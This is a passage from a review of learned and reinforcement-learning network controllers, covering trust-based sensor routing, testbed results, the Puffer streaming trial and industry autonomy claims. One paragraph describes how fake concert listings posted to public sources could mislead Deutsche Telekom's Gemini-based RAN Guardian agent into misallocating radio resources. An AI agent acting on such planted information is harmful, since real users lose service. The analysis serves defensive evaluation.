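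Other losses may be unavoidable. If 32 of the 64 nodes drop every packet and the nodes are placed uniformly at random, the 32 honest nodes leave, on average, about one gap longer than 5 metres along the ward, which no route through honest nodes can cross. A better test would compare each protocol with the best route through honest nodes, to show how many of the lost packets the protocol could have delivered.

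QRT is an easy baseline to beat because it dates from 2012 and delivered only 75% of packets at one packet per second, even with no attackers. Hajar and colleagues chose it because it was the only available learned protocol for medical sensors with a trust scheme. They did not test their trust scores with ordinary shortest-path routing, so it is unclear from the experiments how much of the improvement comes from learning and how much from trust.

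The claim that the protocols suit small devices also needs better evidence. The researchers measured memory use of 26 megabytes for 3R and 107 megabytes for QRT on a desktop computer that simulated the network, not on a sensor node with a few kilobytes of memory.

### Expelling nodes with low trust

Dey and Ghosh's iTRPL uses trust to decide who may stay in an RPL network. Each parent watches its children and calculates

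T = 1 − exp(−150 exp(−0.7 g))

where g is the percentage of a child's operations that went wrong, for example because it dropped or corrupted a packet. A child with a trust of at least 0.5 earns a reward of +1, and one below that gets −1. The root periodically adds up the rewards and learns whether to leave the network as it is or remove the nodes with −1.

Trust under the formula falls steeply, from 0.99 when 5% of operations go wrong to 0.67 at 7% and 0.13 at 10%, crossing 0.5 at about 7.7%. Dey and Ghosh's simulated honest nodes fail up to 10% of the time, so the formula would reject some of them. Their selfish nodes fail 40 to 50% of the time and their malicious ones 80 to 90%, which makes both easy to recognize. The formula would not reject an attacker that misbehaved 7% of the time.

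They tested networks with 10% to 90% malicious nodes in a simulator they wrote in Python. The root made a desirable decision about 82.7% of the time, meaning that it removed nodes when total rewards were low and kept the network unchanged when they were high. This is weak evidence of learning. The root deliberately passed over its preferred option 20% of the time, which would limit even a perfectly trained root to about 87%. A fixed rule that removed distrusted nodes whenever rewards were low would score 100%. The results cannot be compared with those for RRP because they measure decisions rather than packets delivered.

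iTRPL has two further openings for an attacker. When a node changes parents, the new parent asks the old ones for their trust scores and gives recent scores more weight. If all the old scores have lost their weight, the node starts again with full trust, so an attacker may be able to clear its record by waiting. Parents can also be malicious, but the simulated misbehaviour consists of acts such as dropping packets, refusing connections and flooding the network, not of giving false trust scores to others.

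### Sharing Q-tables

A node that learns alone must lose some packets to each attacker before learning to avoid it. In *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Optimization for Secure and Reliable Data Transmission*, Sefati, Sefati and colleagues (2025) let nodes share what they have learned. Each node keeps a Q-table based on remaining energy, distance to the collection point, congestion, path quality and security. The collection point combines the tables, weighting them by each node's energy and performance, and gradually blends the result with earlier values to keep it stable.

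Sharing can spread a warning quickly, but it can also spread a false table. If ten nodes have equal weight and one overstates an attacker's value by 1, the average rises by 0.1. In the earlier example, that would make A and B equal if B's true value were −0.3. A compromised node might gain more weight if it could also exaggerate its energy or performance.

Sefati and colleagues add a check that compares each new measurement of delay and packet loss with a moving average of earlier ones. This catches sudden changes well but can miss gradual ones. Suppose each new reading moves the average 20% of the way towards itself, and an attacker raises its loss rate by one percentage point per interval. The gap between the reading and the average never exceeds 5 points, so an alarm set at 6 points would not go off while losses rose from 0 to 50%. Their design also uses a separate estimate of reliability,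 which might catch the attacker if it keeps a long enough record.

The system was evaluated with GNS3, a network emulator, and attack traffic from Kali Linux, a collection of security tools. This traffic is more realistic than a scripted packet-dropping rate. But GNS3 mainly emulates routers and switches, so it is less suited to testing low-power radio.

### False reports to a central controller

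In an SDWSN, a compromised node can mislead the controller as well as its neighbours. Nunez Segura, Skaperas and colleagues studied two such attacks in *Denial of Service Attacks Detection in Software-Defined Wireless Sensor Networks* (2020).

In a false data flow attack, the attacker sends its neighbours packets with an unknown flow identifier. The neighbours have no rule for these packets, so each neighbour asks the controller for one. An attacker with six neighbours therefore causes six requests at a time. In an earlier study by members of the same group, this attack tripled the number of control packets in the network but reduced delivery by only 2 to 4%.

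In a false neighbour attack, the attacker intercepts the neighbour lists that other nodes send to the controller, changes them and passes them on. The controller then calculates routes from a false map of the network, as in the topology-poisoning attacks on SDNs. The attack doubled the number of control packets and reduced data delivery by 20 to 70%. The controller used an ordinary shortest-path algorithm, so the damage did not depend on machine learning.

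To detect the attacks, Nunez Segura and colleagues recorded the delivery rate and the number of control packets every two minutes. Their program compares new readings with the average from a training period and adds up the differences. If delivery falls from 95% to 75%, the sum grows by 20 points with each reading, while ordinary fluctuations mostly cancel out. They simulated grids of 36 and 100 nodes in Cooja, a sensor-network simulator, and started each attack after eight hours of normal operation. These are the results with 5% of nodes attacking, across both grids and all detector settings:

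| Attack | What the detector monitors | Attacks detected | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| False data flow | Control packets | 60–100% | 18–38 minutes |
| False data flow | Delivery rate | 57–83% | 40–74 minutes |
| False neighbours | Control packets | 20–70% | 50–74 minutes |
| False neighbours | Delivery rate | 80–93% | 12–16 minutes |

Monitoring both signals can therefore indicate which attack is under way. With 20% of nodes attacking, the better signal detected at least 87% of false data flow attacks and 97% of false neighbour attacks. On the larger grid with few attackers, however, monitoring the delivery rate for false neighbours gave a false alarm in 7 to 17% of runs. Each run lasted only ten hours, so this rate is high for a network that has to operate for months.

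Trust schemes can show the opposite trend. Nunez Segura and colleagues cite a 2018 trust-based routing scheme for SDWSNs that, in Wang and colleagues' 100-node simulation, detected 90 to 96% of attacks with 5 attackers but only 60 to 79% with 20. If these figures are the share of attackers caught, four to eight of the 20 would have remained in the network, compared with at most one of the five.

The results probably differ because a network-wide average moves further as more nodes attack, while a trust score depends on reports or observations from neighbours, fewer of whom are then honest. The methods also have different uses, since an alarm about the delivery rate can alert an operator to a problem but does not identify which node a router should avoid.

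### Dead batteries and moving nodes

Honest nodes also fail, and routes have to change when they do. 3R is designed to delay such failures by multiplying each penalty by a factor that grows as a node's own battery drains. The node then advertises a lower value, and its neighbours send traffic elsewhere. Nodes don't have to report their battery levels, but a dishonest node can still advertise any value.

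The energy factor also has little effect when neighbours are reliable. With a trust of 0.99, the penalty for a hop is 0.01, and the largest energy factor, about 2.7, raises it only to 0.027. In the energy experiment, 3R's nodes lasted much longer than QRT's, whose first node ran out of energy after about 12 seconds. The simulated batteries were evidently far too small to represent years of use, and the experiment had no attackers.

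Two studies of interconnection networks, which link processors rather than sensors, show that a router's apparent advantage when nodes fail depends heavily on what it is compared with. In *Resilient Packet Forwarding* (2025), a reinforcement-learning router delivered at least 99% of packets until about 25% of nodes had failed, and about 95% when 40% had failed. With 40% of nodes failed, a greedy router, which always moves a packet closer to its destination, delivered only about 68% because packets got stuck in dead ends.

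*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Adaptive Routing in Eisenstein-Jacobi Interconnection Topologies* (2026) compared a reinforcement-learning router with Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest working path from a complete map. Dijkstra's algorithm delivered the most packets. The learned router nearly matched it with one to three failed nodes and fell slightly behind with four to nine. Learning is therefore useful mainly where no node has a complete and current map, which is usually the case in a sensor network.

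Movement breaks links without disabling nodes. Hajar and colleagues moved two patients, each wearing up to three sensors, at 50 and 100 seconds, while half the nodes were blackholes. 3R's delivery rate dipped slightly and recovered quickly, but QRT had trouble recovering, especially after the second move. The test was fairly mild because at most six of the 64 nodes moved.

*A Reinforcement Learning-Based Telematic Routing Protocol for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2025) compared fixed and mobile underwater networks. Its RL version of RPL delivered 94.3% of packets when nodes were fixed and 92.8% when they moved. The best alternative, which uses hand-written fuzzy rules, delivered 89.2% and 90.5%, so the learned protocol's lead shrank from 5.1 percentage points to 2.3 when nodes moved.

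Adapting to movement can also require trust in other nodes. *Reinforcement Learning based Transmission Range Control in Software Defined Wireless Sensor Networks* (Banerjee, Sufian and colleagues, 2020) trains nodes to save energy by reducing their transmission power, except when the receiver seems about to move out of range. The receiver measures the signal strength and includes it in its acknowledgement, and a stronger signal improves the receiver's rating. The researchers assume that no node is selfish, but a dishonest receiver could overstate the signal strength to improve its rating.

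### Radios, baselines and attackers in the simulator

The radio model in the RRP experiments depends only on range and omits the gradual fading in Liao and Shi's model. With that fading, a node monitoring a neighbour from 80% of the nominal range would fail to overhear 23% of the packets the neighbour forwarded. An honest neighbour would then look worse than the careful attacker in the earlier example, with an apparent failure rate three times the level at which iTRPL withdraws its trust. Retransmissions and better estimates of link quality would help, but the trust scheme would still have to distinguish radio losses from deliberate ones. Interference and jamming make this even harder on real devices. Nunez Segura and colleagues planned to repeat their experiments with a less reliable simulated radio.

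Trust-based routing showed more modest benefits in a comparison with standard RPL. *Trust-aware and Collaborative Routing Protocol for Automatic Fault Diagnosis for IoT Security* (Ghorchian, 2026) added penalties for suspicious behaviour to RPL's usual method of choosing a parent. In Cooja simulations with six network layouts and four types of attack, the trust-aware version delivered more packets in many cases, but it did not beat the standard version in every layout or on every measure. The clearest benefit was that a separate program could detect attacks more easily. The routing rule was not learned, but it would be useful to compare RRP and iTRPL with standard RPL too.

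Most of the simulated attackers do not adapt to the defence. In *Cross-Layer Analysis of Machine Learning Models for Secure and Energy-Efficient IoT Networks*, for example, one of 20 nodes advertises false routes. Hajar and colleagues tested much more varied attacks, with different numbers of attackers, levels of exaggeration and on-off cycles, but they fixed these settings before each run.

In the example with neighbours A and B, B can do more damage by dropping some packets than by dropping all of them. Suppose the node sends four packets per second for 450 seconds and has five neighbours, including B. If B drops everything, the node stops favouring it after a second and then sends it only about 2% of packets, in random trials. About 36 more packets are lost than if A had received them. If B instead drops just under 20%, it remains the first choice, and the extra loss is about 165 packets.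 An automated search that varied the attacker's dropping rate, timing and advertised values could find such strategies, much as REGUARD finds damaging network conditions.

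## Hardware testbeds: what changes outside the simulator

In the simulated hospital ward where RRP routed around attackers, two radios could communicate whenever they were within 5 metres. Real radios are less predictable. In *Constructing Customized Multi-Hop Topologies in Dense Wireless Network Testbeds*, Kauer and Turau (2018) measured the signal loss between 12 identical devices in one room of FIT IoT-LAB, a public testbed in France, and found that distance accounted for only about 14% of the variation. Because of obstacles, reflections and antennas that radiate unevenly, some distant pairs had good links and some close pairs had bad ones. Opening a door or window can also change link quality.

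A hardware testbed consists of real devices set up for controlled, repeatable experiments. D-Cube, a public testbed, has 48 low-power radio devices and can generate WiFi interference at set levels. It runs researchers' programs on the devices and returns measurements such as delivery rate and energy use.

These measurements vary even when the program stays the same. Hydher, Schuss and colleagues (2025), in *APEX*, ran Crystal, a hand-written protocol for collecting sensor data, ten times on D-Cube at each of 16 settings. Energy use varied by up to 36.5 joules between runs at the same setting, more than the 27.5-joule spread among single runs at six different settings. With one run per setting, the lowest transmission power seemed to use the least energy, but over ten runs the highest power had the lowest median energy use. At low power, devices more often miss the message that synchronizes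 them at the start, and they keep their radios on while they wait for it.

Repeating an experiment makes such mistakes less likely. If a protocol's median performance falls short of a requirement, the chance that every run still meets it is at most one in eight with three runs and at most one in 64 with six.

### A neural network with 30 hidden neurons

Poirot and Landsiedel built Dimmer for sensor networks that flood packets instead of routing them. One node transmits a packet, and the nodes that receive it repeat it at almost the same moment, so it spreads through the whole network. More repetitions help the packet survive interference, but they keep the radios on for longer. Dimmer adjusts the number of repetitions, up to a maximum of eight:

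1. A coordinator broadcasts a schedule and the number of repetitions for the next round.
2. Each device sends its data in its own slot of up to 20 milliseconds. It adds two bytes that report what share of packets it has received and how long its radio was on.
3. After the last slot, the coordinator feeds the reports of the ten devices with the worst reception into a neural network. The other inputs are the current number of repetitions and whether any packets were lost in each of the last two rounds.
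4. The neural network raises the number by one, lowers it by one or leaves it unchanged.

If N is the number of repetitions, the reward for a round without losses is

1 − 0.3 × N / 8

and any loss reduces the reward to zero. Three repetitions can therefore earn 0.89 and eight can earn 0.70. If three repetitions give a loss-free round 70% of the time, eight are worth the extra energy only if they do so at least 89% of the time. The reward treats the loss of one packet like the loss of all of them, so it gives little guidance when every setting loses something.

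Poirot and Landsiedel trained the neural network offline on several days of recordings from 18 devices in offices and laboratories, mostly with jammers that used the same type of radio as the sensors. Two design choices helped the trained model work elsewhere. Using only the ten worst reports keeps the input the same size in a larger network, and sorting them makes node numbering irrelevant. A version that used all 18 reports overfitted the training network and wasted energy after brief losses. A version that set the number of repetitions directly, instead of moving it one step up or down, also performed poorly in unfamiliar conditions.

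The TelosB devices have a 4-megahertz processor and 10 kilobytes of working memory. The neural network's 1,053 parameters take up 2.1 kilobytes at two bytes each. To avoid slow decimal arithmetic, the program multiplies each weight by 100 and rounds it to a whole number, so 0.137 becomes 14. A hidden neuron adds up 31 weighted inputs and a constant, and rounding these parameters can shift its total by at most 0.16, which could change a close decision.

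One decision takes 90 milliseconds, more than four times the length of a slot, so the coordinator waits until the end of the round to make it. By then the earliest reports are almost a full round old. Dimmer therefore takes one or two rounds to react to new interference. Going from three repetitions to eight takes five steps, or 20 seconds with the four-second rounds of the 18-device network.

In a test on the 18 devices, jammers blocked the channel 30% of the time for five minutes and later 5% of the time for another five. Dimmer and a conventional, hand-tuned feedback controller each delivered 99.3% of packets. Radios were on for 12.3 milliseconds per slot with Dimmer and 14.4 with the feedback controller, which overshot when interference was light.

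When there is no interference, the nodes take turns using Exp3 to learn whether to relay packets or only receive them. In a five-hour test of this part alone, about four of the 18 devices were not relaying at any one time. This cut radio-on time by 13%, and 99.9% of packets arrived. Some trials caused losses, the first serious ones after half an hour. To prevent repeats, the program resets a node's preference for staying passive after such a failure. This departs from standard Exp3, so the proof of its regret bound does not directly apply.

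### From 18 devices to 48

Poirot and Landsiedel then ran the same neural network on D-Cube without retraining it. The testbed had more than twice as many devices, in a layout they did not know, with WiFi interference instead of the jamming used in training. Five devices sent packets at irregular intervals to a sixth. These are the averages of ten 10-minute runs:

| Protocol | Packets delivered, weaker WiFi interference | Packets delivered, stronger WiFi interference |
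|---|---|---|
| LWB, with a fixed three repetitions | 93.6% | 27% |
| Dimmer | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Crystal | 100% | 99% |

The learned policy clearly transferred, but the difference between 27% and 95.8% overstates what learning contributed. LWB, the protocol Dimmer is based on, stayed on one channel and sent each packet without checking that it had arrived. For this test, Dimmer switched between channels and resent unacknowledged packets. Dimmer also raised its repetitions to the maximum of eight as soon as it detected interference, but the feedback controller performed about as well while the interference lasted. A fixed eight repetitions, with the same channel switching and acknowledgements, would probably have delivered a similar share. Learning helped mainly by saving energy in calm conditions, when the feedback controller swung back and forth.

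Under the stronger interference, Dimmer still lost about four times as many packets as the expert-designed Crystal and used a similar amount of energy. Crystal's designers had tuned its settings for this exact scenario after trial runs on D-Cube. Crystal also listens for noise and adds transmissions before it turns the radio off, while Dimmer has to wait for the next round. An operator who can't run trials at the site may prefer Dimmer, because Crystal's settings might not work as well in a different building.

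Reinforcement learning is not always the best way to automate such trials. Hydher and colleagues tuned Crystal and RPL with a statistical model that predicts the result of each untested setting and how uncertain that prediction is. Two reinforcement-learning methods needed up to 3.25 times as many trials as this model to find the best setting reliably. The researchers compared the methods by drawing repeatedly on recorded testbed runs, because 1,000 separate searches on the devices would have taken years.

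### From five simulated nodes to real ones

Jurado-Lasso and Jurado recently used an even smaller training network, a simulation of five nodes, to learn a table for switching radios on and off. They then copied the table unchanged to real devices on the FIT IoT-LAB testbed in Strasbourg. In a larger network, with nodes up to three hops from the root, every packet arrived under all four traffic patterns. PRIL-M, a hand-written method that works only with strictly periodic traffic, delivered 83% of packets under the periodic pattern. Average power was 0.65 milliwatts with the learned table, 0.75 with PRIL-M, and 1.01 when nodes listened in every scheduled slot.

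In a five-node network of real devices, PRIL-M used slightly less power than the learned table (0.53 milliwatts against 0.56) and delivered 99.5% of packets. The table therefore beat PRIL-M on both power and delivery only in the larger network. The researchers wrote their own version of PRIL-M, which may have affected the comparison, and ran each protocol only three times, for an hour each. Training covered the same four traffic patterns, so the experiment shows transfer to new hardware and a new layout but not to unfamiliar traffic.

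The table holds 1,280 values and takes about 5 kilobytes. Jurado-Lasso and Jurado propose halving its size by multiplying each value by 10 and storing the result as a whole number, and they expect almost no loss of accuracy. Rounding to the nearest tenth could erase a node's preference between listening and sleeping when their values are less than 0.1 apart.

The topology stayed fixed in the hardware tests. In a simulation, one node moved slowly back and forth between two possible parents. The learned method delivered 93.1% of packets, compared with 96.7% for the standard method, so it lost about twice as many. After every change of parent, the node and its new parent have to synchronize again before they can safely skip slots. The learned method kept the radios on for 18% less time, but that saving might not justify the extra packet loss in a network that reports safety alarms.

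### Sensors powered by indoor light

Identical devices can face very different conditions within one building. *ACES* (Fraternali, Balaji and colleagues, 2019) used Q-learning to decide how often solar-powered sensors should take readings. A sensor near a window can take readings often, while one that depends on office lighting has to save energy for nights and weekends.

Five sensors first spent 15 days in different kinds of indoor light, and their recordings were used to build a simulator. Policies trained in the simulator then ran on the same sensors for 31 days. The sensors took a reading every 56 seconds on average and never ran out of energy. Since the training data came from the same five places, this mainly tested whether the simulator modelled the light and the hardware accurately.

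A policy trained only once can become outdated as the seasons or the use of a room change, so the researchers also retrained policies every day on all the data collected so far. New sensors started from a policy trained on other sensors' data, which shortened the initial period of poor performance. In a two-week deployment of 60 sensors, the devices were out of energy for 0.1% of the time, or about 20 minutes each.

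Forty-five of the sensors also had to detect movement. They caught 86% of events, while battery-powered sensors caught every event. A sensor can therefore stay on almost all the time and still miss one event in seven. All the sensors sent their data straight to a mains-powered base station, so the experiment tested adaptation to different energy supplies but not routing. Daily retraining exposes the policies to poisoning by false readings.

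### Routing in a simulator and on software switches

SDN researchers often move only part of the way from simulation to hardware. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Probabilistic Cognitive Routing* (2023), Wang, Xiao and colleagues trained three routing agents in OMNeT++, a packet-level simulator. They then tested the agents for 72 hours on an emulated network of 13 software switches programmed in P4, a language that defines how a switch processes packets.

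Each agent gave every link a weight, and a switch picked the next link at random in proportion to the weights. Two of the agents had the same reward and differed only in how they turned the neural network's outputs into weights. One used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The other used softmax, which raises e to the power of each output and divides each result by the sum of the results.

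If the outputs for three links are 2, 1 and −1, ReLU gives them 67%, 33% and 0% of the packets, while softmax gives them 71%, 26% and 4%. Closing the third link, as ReLU does, is harmless if the other two lead to the destination and have room for the traffic. But if all three outputs are negative, ReLU closes every link.

All three agents learned to avoid packet loss in the simulator, and the ReLU agent had the lowest delay, but the same agent failed on the software switches. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the closed links, which mattered more once conditions differed slightly from the simulation. The two softmax agents ranked in the same order in both environments, so the simulator results were partly predictive. With only one trained agent of each type, chance may also have affected the results.

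The researchers concluded that testing in either environment alone is inadequate. They also trained the controller further in the simulator, using traffic measurements from the software switches. This roughly halved packet loss on the switches, to below 1%, and slightly reduced delay. But the switches were programs sharing one computer, so the test left out the timing and memory limits of real switches. The difference between simulation and a physical network could therefore be larger than in this test.

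### Predicting delay with real measurements

An operator can also use a learned model to predict the effect of a new route before trying it. Such a model is called a digital twin if it is updated to match the real network as it changes. Aykurt, Stephan and colleagues (2024), in *Digital twin opportunities with leveraging graph neural networks on real network data*, trained GNNs to predict the average delay of each traffic flow from measurements on a hardware testbed.

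The standard GNN's predictions were off by 45% on average. Adding the gaps between packets, which show whether traffic arrives in bursts, reduced the error to 35.4%. With that error, the model might predict 13.5 milliseconds for a flow that takes 10. Adding packet-loss data reduced the error to 23.3%, but a planner does not have these data for a route that nobody has used yet.

Aykurt and colleagues argue that simulators miss delays caused by hardware and unexpected patterns of congestion. They did not test their model on simulated data, so they did not measure how much of the error comes from these effects. *Towards a Robust Transport Network With Self-adaptive Network Digital Twin* (Modesto, Borges and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough comparison. It trained a related GNN on data from emulated networks, and on familiar traffic the model's typical error was about 9% to 12% of the typical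 delay. That measure gives more weight to long delays, while an average of percentage errors counts every flow equally, so the two results suggest a gap between emulated and real data but do not show its size.

### A digital twin after traffic drift

A model that starts out accurate can also become outdated. Modesto and colleagues changed the traffic three times on each of three emulated networks, the largest with 128 nodes. Their program compares the distribution of recent traffic rates with that of earlier ones. For example, if 40% of earlier flows but 70% of recent ones run below 5 megabits per second, the distributions differ by 30 percentage points at that speed. When the largest such difference is too big to be chance, the program retrains the twin.

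The researchers scored the twin by dividing the sum of its squared prediction errors by the sum of the squared true delays. Retraining reduced this score by at least 56.7% after every change in traffic. The twin met their target of a score below 0.1 after five of the nine changes with retraining and after two without it.

The last change, to a constant stream that congested the network, was the hardest for the twin. Even with retraining, its errors on two of the three networks were about 1.4 and 3.8, while predicting zero delay for every flow would have given an error of 1.

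The practical test was to predict which of about 25,100 flows would exceed their delay limits. Retraining the twin reduced its wrong predictions from 7,744 to 3,333. However, only 536 flows exceeded their limits, so a program that never predicted a violation would have been wrong only 536 times, though it would be useless as an alarm. The retrained twin could have missed at most 536 violations, so at least 2,797 of its errors were false alarms.

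The experiment also made retraining easier because measurements with the correct delays were already available for every new traffic pattern, whereas a real operator would have to collect them after the change. The detector compared traffic over a window of about 7,000 seconds, close to the time of the first change, and shorter windows caused more false alarms. It monitored only traffic rates, so it could miss a network change that left those rates the same.

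### Mixed hardware, size and time

The sensor experiments used one model of device at a time. Hydher and colleagues tested both old and new devices on D-Cube, but ran a different protocol on each. In a mixed network, a device with a stronger radio may reach one whose replies are too weak to get back, and a slow processor may delay a decision that a faster one could make within a slot. None of these tests measured how a learned controller performs in a mixed network.

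Testbeds can also make a network look simpler than it is. At most FIT IoT-LAB sites, every radio can reach every other directly at full power, so no packet needs a relay. Kauer and Turau showed how to create longer routes by reducing transmission power and receiver sensitivity and by leaving out some devices. Their measurements in Grenoble showed that a network could be eight hops deep with a safety margin of 15 decibels in signal loss. A margin of 5 decibels allowed up to 15 hops, but small changes in radio conditions could then create shortcuts that changed the topology.

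Most of the runs were short. Dimmer's runs on D-Cube lasted ten minutes and those by Jurado-Lasso and Jurado lasted an hour, while batteries in such networks should last for years. The ACES test lasted a month, but that was still too short to cover the change from summer to winter.

### Jammers that follow a timetable

The interference in these tests did not respond to the protocol. On the 18-device network, the jammers sent 13-millisecond bursts at regular intervals. Even at the heaviest level, the pause between bursts was longer than a 20-millisecond slot, so every slot had at least 7 milliseconds free of jamming. Repeating packets more times could therefore get them through.

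A deliberate attacker could disrupt Dimmer by jamming only the slot in which it sends its schedule. Dimmer uses the same channel for the schedule every round, and a node that misses it cannot take part in that round. With the one-second rounds used on D-Cube, the jammer would need to transmit for at most 2% of the time. The neural network could not prevent this, because its new setting is sent in the same message as the schedule.

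A compromised device could also report that it receives nothing. Dimmer treats a missing report as if the device had received nothing, so it could not tell a broken device from a dishonest one. Either would take up one of the ten places in the neural network's input and might increase the number of repetitions, which would drain every battery in the network faster. Poirot and Landsiedel did not test false reports.

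An automated search for the most damaging jamming times or reports would need many runs, but Hydher and colleagues note that a shared testbed may give a researcher only an hour a day. At that rate, 1,000 ten-minute trials would take 167 days.

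## Evidence from live networks

On a live network, people react to what the controller does, and conditions change in unscripted ways. The evidence from such networks consists of one large randomized trial and reports from operators and vendors. The trial measured how learned controllers affected real users, but it tested video streaming rather than routing. The reports describe systems that control networks, but they rarely compare the results with what would have happened without those systems.

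### The Puffer trial

In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) tested video controllers on Puffer, a free website that streams live television. The server cuts each programme into pieces of about two seconds and stores several versions of each. A controller picks which version of each piece to send. A larger version gives a sharper picture, but playback stalls if it arrives late.

Puffer, a video-streaming website, randomly assigned each visit to a controller, and viewers did not know which one they had. In just over a year, it streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 users. The main comparison ran for about eight months of that year and covered 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of video. Random assignment gave every controller a similar mix of viewers and connections, so any difference too large to be due to chance came from the controllers.

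| Controller | How it chooses | Time stalled | Picture quality (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBA | A simple rule based on how much video the player has in reserve | 0.19% | 16.56 |
| MPC-HM | Plans ahead using recent download speeds | 0.22% | 16.61 |
| RobustMPC-HM | A more cautious version of MPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 |
| Pensieve | An RL policy trained in simulation | 0.17% | 16.26 |
| Fugu | Plans ahead using a neural network trained on Puffer's own data | 0.13% | 16.64 |

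Pensieve, for which the REGUARD search later found damaging conditions, beat BBA in its developers' tests. With real users, it gave a worse picture than BBA and did not clearly reduce stalls. The comparison is slightly unfair to Pensieve because it aims for a high data rate, while the other four algorithms aim for picture quality and were given quality measurements for every version of the video.

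Stalls are hard to measure because only 4% of streams had any. Even with at least 2.5 years of video per controller, the 95% confidence intervals for the share of time spent stalled were between ±13% and ±21% of the measured value. The difference between Pensieve's 0.17% and BBA's 0.19% could therefore easily be chance. Halving such an interval usually takes four times as much data, which here would be about ten years of video per controller. Earlier studies claimed improvements of 3 to 25% from experiments that lasted hours or days.

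Facebook tested a controller similar to Pensieve on 30 million streams and could not detect a change in stalls either. It did find a 1.6% increase in data rate, according to an earlier draft by Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019).

Fugu was the only controller that beat BBA on both stalls and picture quality. Its neural network predicts how long each version would take to arrive, and an ordinary planning program uses those predictions to choose one. A few seconds later, the server has the true arrival time and can add it to the training data.

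The training data mattered as much as the controller's design. Yan and colleagues trained another copy of Fugu in an emulator that replayed recorded connection speeds, and with real users it did far worse than every other controller. They also retrained Pensieve on speeds recorded from Puffer's viewers, which helped somewhat, but it still did worse than BBA. Recorded speeds leave out other traffic on the path, changes in delay and the effect of a file's size on how fast it downloads. More representative recordings therefore do not make up for a simulator that responds unrealistically.

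Yan and colleagues retrained Fugu every day during the trial, but versions up to 11 months old did about as well. They warn that Fugu could still fail badly for a user on an unfamiliar kind of network.

The trial is several years old, used a single university server and included no deliberate attacks. A video controller's mistake also affects mainly one viewer, while a routing controller's mistake can affect everyone whose traffic shares a link. HARP, which splits traffic across a whole network, was tested on a production network's changing topology only in replay.

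### An agent that prepares for crowds

Deutsche Telekom put an AI agent called RAN Guardian into service in November 2025. RAN stands for radio access network. The system uses Google's Gemini 2.5 language model and consists of several agents:

1. One searches public sources, such as event listings and social media, for coming events in Germany, and estimates their size and location.
2. Another checks whether nearby antennas can handle the expected traffic, monitors them during the event and recommends changes if they become too busy.
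3. A third makes the changes, for example by reallocating radio resources or adjusting the configuration, and records what it did.

Deutsche Telekom reports that work that used to take about an hour now takes a few minutes. The time saved helps the operator's staff but does not measure robustness. The company gives no figures for how often the agent was wrong or how phones performed at similar events without it.

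The first step also gives outsiders a way to influence the controller. Advertising a fake concert on enough websites might cause the agent to prepare for a crowd that never comes, possibly leaving a real crowd elsewhere with worse service. The agent automatically verifies the information it gathers, but Deutsche Telekom does not explain how. If it only compares public sources, an attacker could post to several of them. Checking actual antenna load would limit the damage, because antennas near the fake concert would show no increase in traffic.

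### HPE's self-driving network

HPE, which owns the network manufacturer Juniper, sells a system that diagnoses and repairs faults in the networks of offices, hospitals and schools. Techzine's *HPE Networking firmly takes the wheel of the self-driving network* quotes Rami Rahim, head of HPE's networking business, as saying that "robots" proactively address about 70 to 80% of all tickets. A ticket is a record of a problem, and addressing it does not necessarily mean resolving it.

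HPE's Sudheer Matta told Techzine that "efficacy" had risen to 80%, fallen to 60% and then risen to 70%. The article does not define efficacy or explain the fall. If HPE added harder problems, the percentage could have fallen even as the system improved. *Automation is old school* (Rahim, 2026) also gives a range of 70 to 80%, but as an upper estimate of the share of working time that IT staff spend on configuration and troubleshooting.

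According to Juniper's documentation, customers choose which kinds of action the system may take without asking. In a Juniper demonstration, the system can repair a stuck switch port by itself, but only after the customer turns that option on. HPE likewise promises automatic repairs only with permission.

The permissions cover actions with very different risks. In May 2026, HPE (2026) announced several new ones. One lets the system correct errors in the settings that divide a physical network into separate virtual ones, because such errors can silently discard a device's traffic. The repair is narrow, and a person can compare the settings before and after. Another lets the system change the frequency band, channel width and power of Wi-Fi transmitters, and go beyond preset ranges based on usage patterns it has learned. This may help in a crowded building, but it removes a simple limit on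 the effects of a bad decision. The announcement does not give an outer limit.

The UK Ministry of Justice, an HPE customer, reports about 75% fewer service desk tickets. Its technology director, Nava Ramanan, says only that HPE's approach contributed to the reduction. Over four years, the ministry also changed how it runs its network and took over the management of around 15,000 devices, so the 75% figure can't show how much of the improvement came from the automatic repairs.

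### What the autonomy levels measure

TM Forum, a telecommunications industry association, rates networks from 0, where people do everything by hand, to 5, where the network needs no human intervention. TM Forum's *Where are operators on the path to truly autonomous networks?* treats Level 4 as the point where a network moves from automation that people have defined to making its own decisions. A Level 4 system monitors the network, analyses problems, decides what to do and does it, while people still help to set its goals (Telecoms Tech News, 2026).

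TM Forum awards a Level 4 rating for one kind of task in one part of an operator's network. In June 2026, the Australian operator NBN Co received this rating for handling a weather condition that bends radio signals and disrupts fixed wireless connections. With Ericsson's system, an AI agent predicts the disruption, finds its cause and carries out a repair, which it can automatically undo. The standard procedure runs without human intervention. By then, TM Forum had awarded 40 Level 4 ratings to 17 operators.

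Some in the industry think this standard is too low. Di Piazza, quoted in Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today*, argues that automating a single function does not amount to Level 4.

Surveys of whole companies disagree about where operators stand:

- In a TM Forum survey, 21% of respondents put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. The survey had 125 respondents from 80 companies, so the margin of error is about 7 percentage points and the increase could be chance.
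- IBM found 6% of operators at Level 4, and its figures imply another 22% at Level 3.
- An Accenture study, also cited by Fierce Network, put 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1.
- Nvidia's survey in February 2026 found 88% of organizations between Levels 1 and 3, according to Computer Weekly's *How AI is being used to manage networks*. Only about a quarter of the responses came from operators.

IBM's figures put 28% of operators at Level 3 or 4, while Accenture's put only 21% above Level 1. Different samples may explain part of the gap, but the definitions also leave room for judgement. TM Forum considers its own assessment tool too subjective and is revising it.

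Even an accurate rating would measure how much a system does without people, not how well it copes with failures or false information. Guy Lupo of TM Forum similarly says in TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* that a network can be at Level 4 without being trusted. In a survey by TM Forum and IBM, 72% of operators believed that their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence for it.

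### Counts without a comparison

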